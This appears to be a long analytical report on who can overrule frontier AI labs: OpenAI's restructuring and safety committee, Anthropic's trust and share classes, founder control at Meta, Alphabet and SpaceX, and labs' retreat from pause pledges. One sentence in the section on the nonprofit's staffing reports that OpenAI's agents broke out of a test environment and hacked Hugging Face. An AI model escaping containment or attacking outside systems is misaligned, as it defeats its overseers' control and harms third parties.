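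In 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created a commercial subsidiary that the nonprofit managed. OpenAI capped investors' profits, at 100 times their stake for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also kept the right to govern AGI. Microsoft, the main investor, had rights to OpenAI's other technology but not to AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell it.

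In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would have focused on charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had authority over the charity's assets, pushed back. On October 28, 2025 they let a revised plan go ahead in return for 20 concessions. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan.

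| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can block decisions on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows tenfold |

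The nonprofit lost a great deal compared with 2019, but it kept much more than it would have under OpenAI's proposal of ten months earlier, almost entirely because of two state officials. The California inquiry lasted about a year and a half, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists among the inquiry's results that OpenAI would prioritize safety and stay in the state.

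### The concessions on safety

The most important concession reverses the usual PBC rule for decisions on safety and security. In those decisions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The official Delaware list also keeps the Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit. The committee can require precautions, including halting a model's release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though the chair may attend the company's board meetings and see the same information as its directors.

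The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shares, reaching two-thirds without the nonprofit's 26 percent would take about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. As Not For Private Gain points out, investors could still use this power against a director they considered too devoted to the mission.

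The attorneys general can enforce these terms on the public's behalf, which the shareholders of an ordinary PBC cannot do. They meet senior executives at least quarterly, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights. They may hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine the transaction.

The mission-only duty covers everything the Safety and Security Committee decides but doesn't explicitly extend to lobbying, where profit and mission might also conflict. The committee's older powers apparently depend on a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. The duty also can't correct a director's sincere but mistaken estimate of the danger.

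However, the nonprofit's right to additional shares depends on OpenAI's stock rising at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit, whose committee can halt a release, a reason to favor speed.

In its charter of principles, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This is the most direct answer any lab has written to the racing problem. The settlement required OpenAI to adopt the charter, but the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the coalition thinks it would have to be there to be legally binding.

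### OpenAI's first year under the agreement

The best evidence that the committee does something is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued over its turn to profit. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He reported no pushback.

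So the veto has some practical effect. But the testimony leaves open which models the committee delayed, for how long, and over what danger. Because the committee predates the restructuring, it is also unclear whether it made the requests before or after October 2025. The lack of pushback might mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

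The committee's independence depends on the nonprofit's board. Nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the company's board, according to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card*. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher whom OpenAI appointed on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the settlement's deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. These nine therefore form a majority when the nonprofit decides whether to remove the company's directors, including themselves. The settlement requires directors who sit on both boards to attend annual training on their separate duties.

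Some of these directors also do business with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. These ties don't prove that the directors would trade safety for revenue. But the company's board decides for itself which of its directors are independent, and the usual legal test of a board's good faith assumes directors without such ties. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor, thinks the settlement gives stronger protection than the earlier proposals did. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes her as saying of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

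The shortage of staff may be more serious. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has hired anyone to help oversee the company, though it has hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The committee has only a handful of part-time members who meet occasionally, while a lab can train and test several models at once, so they depend heavily on what employees choose to tell them. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody outside could tell whether the committee had heard about earlier containment failures. The coalition is an advocate, and its finding covers only public evidence, so the committee may have had staff help that OpenAI never announced.

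OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a few facts. The agreement requires an annual public report on its progress toward the mission, and the first was due around the first anniversary of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked that the report disclose each time the committee had delayed or halted a model, the committee's funding and staff, and how OpenAI interprets "safety and security". The coalition also wanted a promise that the nonprofit would keep its powers after a stock-market listing.

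The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also names the nonprofit that supervises the company as a defendant. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, which apply to businesses of every legal form, so the attorney general could have brought it even if OpenAI had no special structure.

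### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of stock

Anthropic was never a charity, and its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees Anthropic says it has insulated from any financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that it is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a stated aim rather than for the benefit of particular people, as in most trusts. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors. Under the original design they would gain a majority as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money, so outside capital was supposed to strengthen the Trust.

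Trust-appointed directors became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust's influence, found the company's announcement of the new majority. By early October, one of the Trust's four seats was empty, so the Trust had chosen only three of the six directors, though it had the right to choose most of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), citing the company's own documents, notes that the charter then in force gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie.

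The stock-market listing in November brought a more elaborate arrangement.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
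| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' control doesn't depend on their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their holdings at about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly 9 percent of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of that, but their single Class F share would still carry 50.1 percent of the general vote. If most of the founders can't agree, that share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of Class A holders. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public shareholders would then elect the minority of the board, and the Trust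 would still elect the majority.

The trustees cannot stop a model themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic states in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors.

Suppose the four Trust-appointed directors think a new model is too dangerous to release and the chief executive disagrees. The four can outvote the other three, and a board can ordinarily fire a chief executive who defies it, but the matter has to reach the board first. Kevin Frazier, who directs a university program on AI law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such a release. OpenAI's committee has the clearer power to halt a particular model, and Anthropic's Trust-appointed directors are chosen by people with less financial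 reason to ignore danger, but neither company has both safeguards.

The trustees' backgrounds also affect how they would use their power. Lichtenberg lists four trustees: a global-health executive who serves as chair, the head of a national-security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist who advises the government. The fifth seat was empty in late October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the group looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees are used to making consequential decisions, but they would need technical advice to question a lab's account of its own model, and much of the best advice is inside the lab.

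### Who can overrule the Trust

The founders can't simply vote out the Trust's directors, because the power to elect and remove them generally belongs to the Class T share. The founders' 50.1 percent covers general matters and the remaining directors.

The rules for changing the Trust itself have been hard for outsiders to see. The charter that loops examined before the listing gave other shareholders no way to override the trustees. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. Any power to abolish the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in a separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not then published. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust without its consent. The paper nevertheless judged Anthropic's structure better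 than OpenAI's.

The listing shifted this power toward insiders. Mowshowitz read the S-1 closely and concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees would presumably do so by voting the Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that Anthropic planned to give staff tie-breaking votes on some corporate questions.

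On that reading, the Trust is safe from public investors and from founders who act alone. It would be vulnerable when it most needed protection, when trustees wanted to stop something that management and staff both wanted to do. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days after investors and employees revolted, even though the employees had no special vote. A formal vote at Anthropic could let safety-minded staff defend the Trust against the founders, or it could help the founders defeat the Trust.

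The trustees choose their own successors. This keeps investors out of the process, but it also means nobody outside the trust can replace a trustee who has stopped paying attention. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

### What the stock market adds

Investors bought 1.127 billion Anthropic shares at $83 each, or almost $94 billion of stock, in an offering that Anthropic reported closed on November 20, 2026. The shares gave them very little control. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that Class A holders' votes generally would not affect the outcome of any vote. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that can exempt a firm from some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors.

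A listing does force a company to disclose more, and investors can sue over misleading statements in its filings. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is an unusual warning. Lawyers fill prospectuses with everything that might go wrong, because a disclosed risk is harder to sue over later, so the warning is not necessarily a confession. Mowshowitz thinks the filing mentions the danger too briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine, and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic has a reason to do all of this if it wants to sound normal to investors.

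In Mowshowitz's summary, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's filing is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. OpenAI's early risk scale rated AI that could do this entirely on its own as Critical. The warning to investors doesn't show that Anthropic will be careless in pursuing this goal, but it does show that the company believes stopping would threaten its commercial survival.

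Anthropic's spending commitments add to the commercial pressure. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Fortune reported in November that the amended filing gave about $895 billion for all future spending commitments. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites the same filing for revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal about 20 years of revenue. Revenue has been growing fast and the payments are spread over years, so Anthropic isn't obviously overextended. But it made these commitments on the assumption that it will keep selling better models. After a long halt, it would still owe the payments but wouldn't have the growth it had counted on.

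Investors who can't outvote the founders can still put pressure on a company by refusing to buy more stock, since a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and keep staff. OpenAI may face more of this pressure because its nonprofit has more explicit powers that investors could dislike. One observer told Fortune that if the structure kept OpenAI from getting a good price at its own listing, it would be no surprise if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

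### Whether the structures loosen as costs rise

Lévesque, a law professor, compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She argues that their behavior converges despite their different legal forms, with each company "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". In her view, AI is so expensive that every lab has to satisfy the people who pay for it.

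OpenAI's history fits this well. It gave up pure nonprofit status in 2019 to raise money, then gave up the profit cap and the nonprofit's claim on AGI in 2025 while preparing to raise much more. Anthropic's history fits less well. The Trust went from one of five board seats to the right to fill four of seven while the company raised about $141 billion, and the founders' special share was designed to resist investors. Insiders' power grew with Anthropic's need for capital, which is a different worry from the one about shareholders. Lévesque's word "any" is also too strong if Kolter's testimony is accurate, because a company that always put money first would have fought the delays.

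Google's AI lab operates without such limits. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. They pursued, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they reasoned that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that May. Alphabet, Google's parent, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Its directors have no public purpose to balance against profit, and no outside body chooses a majority of them.

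Defenders of OpenAI and Anthropic can fairly say that both have accepted limits that Google refused. Those limits still allow a great deal of risk-taking, so the comparison doesn't answer the charge that the labs are unfit by an absolute standard. OpenAI had also proposed to give up its strongest limit, control by its nonprofit. The attorneys general could insist that the nonprofit keep control because the business had grown out of a charity. They had no such power over Anthropic or Google.

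## Founders and controlling shareholders

A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to decide most shareholder matters. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta this way, Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet. OpenAI has no controlling shareholder, yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, defeated a board that had full legal power to fire him. Votes are therefore only part of what determines who can overrule the head of a lab.

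Votes and legal documents give formal control, but practical control depends on whether staff keep working, investors keep paying and partners keep supplying computing power after someone has used those votes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control so that it requires both. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping can still change the outcome, and they must answer for it if they don't. The paper calls an authority to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact," and OpenAI's directors tested theirs in 2023.

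### The firing and return of Sam Altman

At that time the board of OpenAI's nonprofit governed the whole organization, including the business that sold ChatGPT. Investors elected none of the directors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. Most directors were independent, and the independent ones held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's dismissal. The board had more legal power over the business than OpenAI's nonprofit has today.

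Four of the six directors used that power on Friday, November 17, 2023. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy center. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board and that this hindered its work, but they gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as the board's chairman. Brockman quit the company the same day.

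More of the reasons came out in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that Sutskever had first approached her with serious concerns, and that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty rather than any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

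Support for the dismissal collapsed over a weekend. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join the two men at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated them. The signatories included Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman three days earlier. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs.

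On November 21, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor became its chairman. Altman didn't regain his board seat until the following March, after an outside review.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review for a committee of the new board. It interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. OpenAI published only a summary of the report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." WilmerHale also found that the directors had rushed, had not warned important stakeholders or made a full inquiry, and had given Altman no chance to answer their concerns. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability,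 O'Brien and Hadero reported. Citing the law firm's findings, he added that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security."

### What the failed dismissal proves

Critics of the labs conclude that formal power over a successful AI company gives little real control. The directors had the votes, no financial stake and a duty to the mission, and they still lost within a week. On this view, any board that tries to stop a popular founder on safety grounds will meet the same resistance from people whose careers and savings depend on the company.

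The rival reading is that these particular directors used their power badly. The board told staff that it had lost confidence in their chief executive but gave them no evidence. Sutskever had been worrying for a year, long enough to collect documents, consult Murati and prepare Microsoft. If the board had done all this and had been able to point to a specific danger, it might have kept enough employees on its side to survive.

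WilmerHale's findings support much of the second reading. The firm worked for the successors of the directors whose conduct it examined, and outsiders can't check the summary against the full report, but nobody disputes that the old board gave very little explanation. The trial didn't settle the matter either. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's turn toward profit, and the judge dismissed them after accepting an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI.

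A more tactful board would still have faced the main problem, which was that Microsoft's offer to hire the employees made their threat to leave credible. They could walk out and keep their colleagues, pay and access to computing power. The board could have kept the company's name and legal rights while the work moved to an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit above it. If the directors had acted because they thought a model was dangerous, holding firm might only have changed which company built the next one.

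The episode is weaker evidence about safety vetoes in particular. If Taylor's account is right, the directors weren't trying to stop a dangerous product. Their complaint still bears on safety, because a board can't judge a risk if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it. Directors who learn of a major product from social media are failing at the first step in Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition. But firing a famous chief executive is much harder than delaying a model, so a narrower power may be easier to use. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee testified that the committee had formally requested two delays without any pushback.

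### Who holds the votes now

The table shows formal power at five American labs. The voting-share figures for Meta and Alphabet are from April 2026, and the figure for SpaceX is from its stock-market listing in June.

| Lab | Who can formally overrule its head on safety | Who has power over them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board |
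| Anthropic | The company's board | Mainly the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which founders and employees together can apparently overrule |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Page (27.4% of votes) and Brin (25.3%), if they agree |
| Meta | The company's board | Zuckerberg himself (60.8%) |
| SpaceX | The company's board, though it can't dismiss him | Musk himself (82.3%) |

All three controlled companies have a special class of stock with ten votes per share. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds 99.8 percent of that class. The share counts in Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) imply that he has about 13.5 percent of the company's shares and more than four times that proportion of the votes. Meta's directors need his votes to keep their seats. This includes the eleven of its twelve 2026 nominees who counted as independent, which under stock-exchange rules mainly means that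 they have no significant ties to the company.

Musk's position is stronger. SpaceX bought xAI, the lab Musk had founded, in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would hold 82.3 percent of the votes after the listing if the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares, and SpaceX (2026) later confirmed that they had used it in full. Musk also controls the special class of shares, which elects a majority of the board by itself. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter of protest in which large investors observed that only holders of this class can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, so he cannot be removed without his own votes.

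Alphabet is different because its two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, share control. Together they hold 52.7 percent of the votes, according to figures in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). If they disagree, neither can win a vote without other shareholders. Neither is chief executive, and the board has an independent chair, so the founders don't make the daily decisions about AI. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, can overrule Google DeepMind, and the founders together can replace the board that employs him.

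### What the controllers have done with their power

Shareholder votes are the clearest record of a controller's choices. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, one proposal asked for a yearly report on the unethical or improper use of outside data in the company's AI, including the risks to public welfare. Meta's board called the report unnecessary, saying the company already reviewed such risks. Another proposal sought an assessment of generative-AI chatbots, according to Boardroom Alpha. Shareholders rejected the outside proposals (Barchart, 2026). Holders of about 92 percent of the votes took part (Meta, 2026), so Zuckerberg alone had about two-thirds of the votes present and could have passed any of the proposals.

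Alphabet's shareholders rejected three proposals on AI in June, covering board oversight of AI, AI-generated misinformation and the use of data in AI (Boardroom Alpha, 2026). Page and Brin together hold a majority of the votes and could have passed any proposal they both supported, so each one must have lacked the support of at least one of them.

The rejected proposals would have been fairly easy to carry out. They were mostly requests for reports, on subjects closer to privacy and misinformation than to catastrophe. A controlling shareholder might sensibly think another report would achieve nothing. But the votes show that at both companies, outside shareholders cannot obtain even information about AI risks unless a founder agrees.

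Decisions about what to release matter more. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.1 models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could download and alter them. Zuckerberg defended the policy in a signed essay, arguing that wide scrutiny makes open models safer and that Meta could afford to give its models away because it didn't depend on selling access to them. Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, so if he was wrong about the danger, no later vote could correct the mistake. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. This change might reflect greater caution, but it would also serve Meta's interests if the company had come to see its best models as too valuable to share.

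In early 2025, Brin, who had held no executive title since 2019, complained in a memo to Google's AI staff that the company's products had too many filters and urged staff to trust users more. The memo leaked to the press. Few employees would treat such a message as just a colleague's opinion, but it doesn't prove that Google removed any particular safeguard, and many filters have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

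Musk has publicly supported outside limits. In August 2024 he urged California to pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill, even though it would have applied to xAI. In September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Musk wrote "Dario is right," as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators permanent access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues record no such promise from Musk. The missing promise is better evidence of his position than the endorsement, because he could have ordered such access at SpaceX without persuading any shareholder.

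### The argument that control protects safety

A respectable defense of founder control is that a founder whom investors can't remove is free to accept the loss from delaying a profitable model. Otherwise, disappointed investors with enough votes could replace the people who ordered the delay. Meta's board argues similarly, though without mentioning AI safety, that the company's two classes of stock let directors and managers focus on the long term. Shareholders who want equal votes reply, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, that one man shouldn't have majority control of a company when he owns only a small part of it.

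A founder who controls a company's votes but owns a minority of its shares bears only part of the financial cost of caution. Suppose a delay would cut Meta's market value by $100 billion. Zuckerberg's shares would lose about $13.5 billion. The other shareholders would lose the remaining $86.5 billion and could not stop him, which is good if the danger is real.

Likewise, if a reckless release added $100 billion to the company's value, Zuckerberg would gain only about $13.5 billion, so he has less financial reason to approve it than a sole owner would. Because he has less money at stake and nobody can overrule him, his own beliefs and ambitions matter more. A founder with this much control who thinks the danger is serious can hold back for longer than an ordinary chief executive could, but one who thinks it is exaggerated, or who badly wants to be first, can go ahead over everyone's objections.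 Whether voting control helps therefore depends on the judgment of the person who holds it.

Financial results can't settle the matter. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's figures on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are the best placed to demand extra votes, so founder control may not have caused the difference. A company can also earn good returns for its shareholders while creating large risks for everyone else.

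In a convincing case of a controller protecting safety, the controller would accept a large and visible loss, give a safety reason before the outcome was known, and have no obvious commercial motive. Outside investors would have opposed the decision and would have had the votes to block it at an ordinary company. In a convincing case of the opposite, the controller would override staff or directors who warned of a serious danger, when an independent board would probably have listened to them.

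By this measure, the known cases are disappointing. Zuckerberg's caution about open releases has a plausible commercial explanation. Musk supported SB 1047, which would have imposed costs on xAI, but it would have imposed them on rivals too, and the governor vetoed it before any company had to bear them. Anthropic resisted the Department of War's pressure over military uses of its models at real risk to its business. The founders did not yet have their special share, so this is evidence that a lab's leaders will sometimes risk harm to the business, but not that they need 50.1 percent of the votes to do it. OpenAI's committee obtained its delays at a company with no controlling shareholder. Brin's memo gives the critics some support, but it falls well short of showing a controller overriding a warning about catastrophe.

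Labs could supply better evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each lab to name the person responsible for a decision, and to publish how many decisions were challenged, how many were changed as a result and how many were stopped. They consider the number changed the most informative, since a healthy organization may correct a plan before anyone has to halt it. At a controlled company, the useful figure would be how often the founder gave way to a subordinate's warning. If that never happened over many risky releases, it would suggest that the founder's supposed independence from investors extends to everyone else.

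Even a well-intentioned controller has less protection than the voting figures suggest. Extra votes protect a founder from dismissal by shareholders, but that may not be the main pressure on a lab that pauses while its rivals continue. Staff can leave a founder who stops work for too long, just as they threatened to leave OpenAI's board in 2023, when Altman's supporters won without a shareholder vote. Lenders and suppliers still expect to be paid. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the capital already committed to AI will prevent companies from slowing down.

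A founder's control can also outlast the founder whose judgment justified it. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had once sought a controlling stake in OpenAI and wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Altman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit and had a strong incentive to describe him unfavorably. But anyone who defends founder control because a particular founder takes the danger seriously needs to know who will hold the votes next.

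## Voluntary safety commitments and acts of restraint

Lab leaders can also limit themselves by promising in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Outsiders can't enforce most of these promises, so the labs' record of keeping them is a fair test of whether they can police themselves. The test is most useful when keeping a promise would have required a lab to give up computing power, revenue or its lead.

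### Two early pledges

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups, which it described as integrating the work more deeply into its research. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to the promised fifth.

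OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of its 2023 computing supply, but only insiders could check whether it delivered, because the company didn't publish how much computing power it had or how much the team received. The pledge was also modest, because OpenAI has bought far more computing power since, and a fifth of the 2023 supply would have become a smaller share of the total every year. The company formally has until July 2027 to fulfill the pledge.

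In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions, before a summit in Paris the following February. Each also agreed to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had frameworks by the deadline, but xAI had only a draft.

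The companies set their own thresholds, so the Seoul pledge was easy to satisfy on paper. But it included no exception for rivals' actions, and several of the companies have since adopted one.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original explanation that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It withdrew that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

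Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful lab paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

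The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a highly capable model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

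Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting its policy. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic has adopted roughly that rule as policy, and it kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely consider the revision a broken commitment. Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, so it broke no rule about revisions. Still, a promise to stop is worth much less if the company can withdraw it once stopping looks expensive.

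Version 3.0 also added disclosure duties, even as Anthropic promised less about what it will do. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and must say so when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the danger from rivals to justify going ahead, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Two months later, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the company let the Trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

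The other large labs also made their precautions depend on their rivals. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this clause.

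Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) originally provided that the lab would pause development or deployment, or add other protections, if a model reached a warning threshold before the precautions were ready. In February 2025 the lab added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. It reasoned that some precautions do society much less good unless every developer takes them. Securing a model against theft, for example, does much less good if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere.

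In *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the framework's critical level of risk if it couldn't reduce the danger. But the thresholds covered only what a model would "uniquely enable", so a capability already available elsewhere might not trigger them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that by the summer of 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, had concluded that all four labs had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

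These clauses have a sensible motive, because a precaution may do no good if it only sends customers to a more dangerous product. But when every lab reasons this way, small additions to the risk can accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one careless release creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and each similar model after it adds only 2 percentage points because much of the danger is already there. Four more labs could release such models, each accurately claiming to have added little, and bring the total to 18 percent. A rule based on absolute risk would have stopped all five releases, while one based on added risk would have stopped only the first, and the lab responsible for that release may have had no rule.

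### OpenAI's two frameworks

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is designed to meet the baseline requirements of frontier AI laws, including California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain compared the two and called the new one a watered-down version. The table lists the differences it found.

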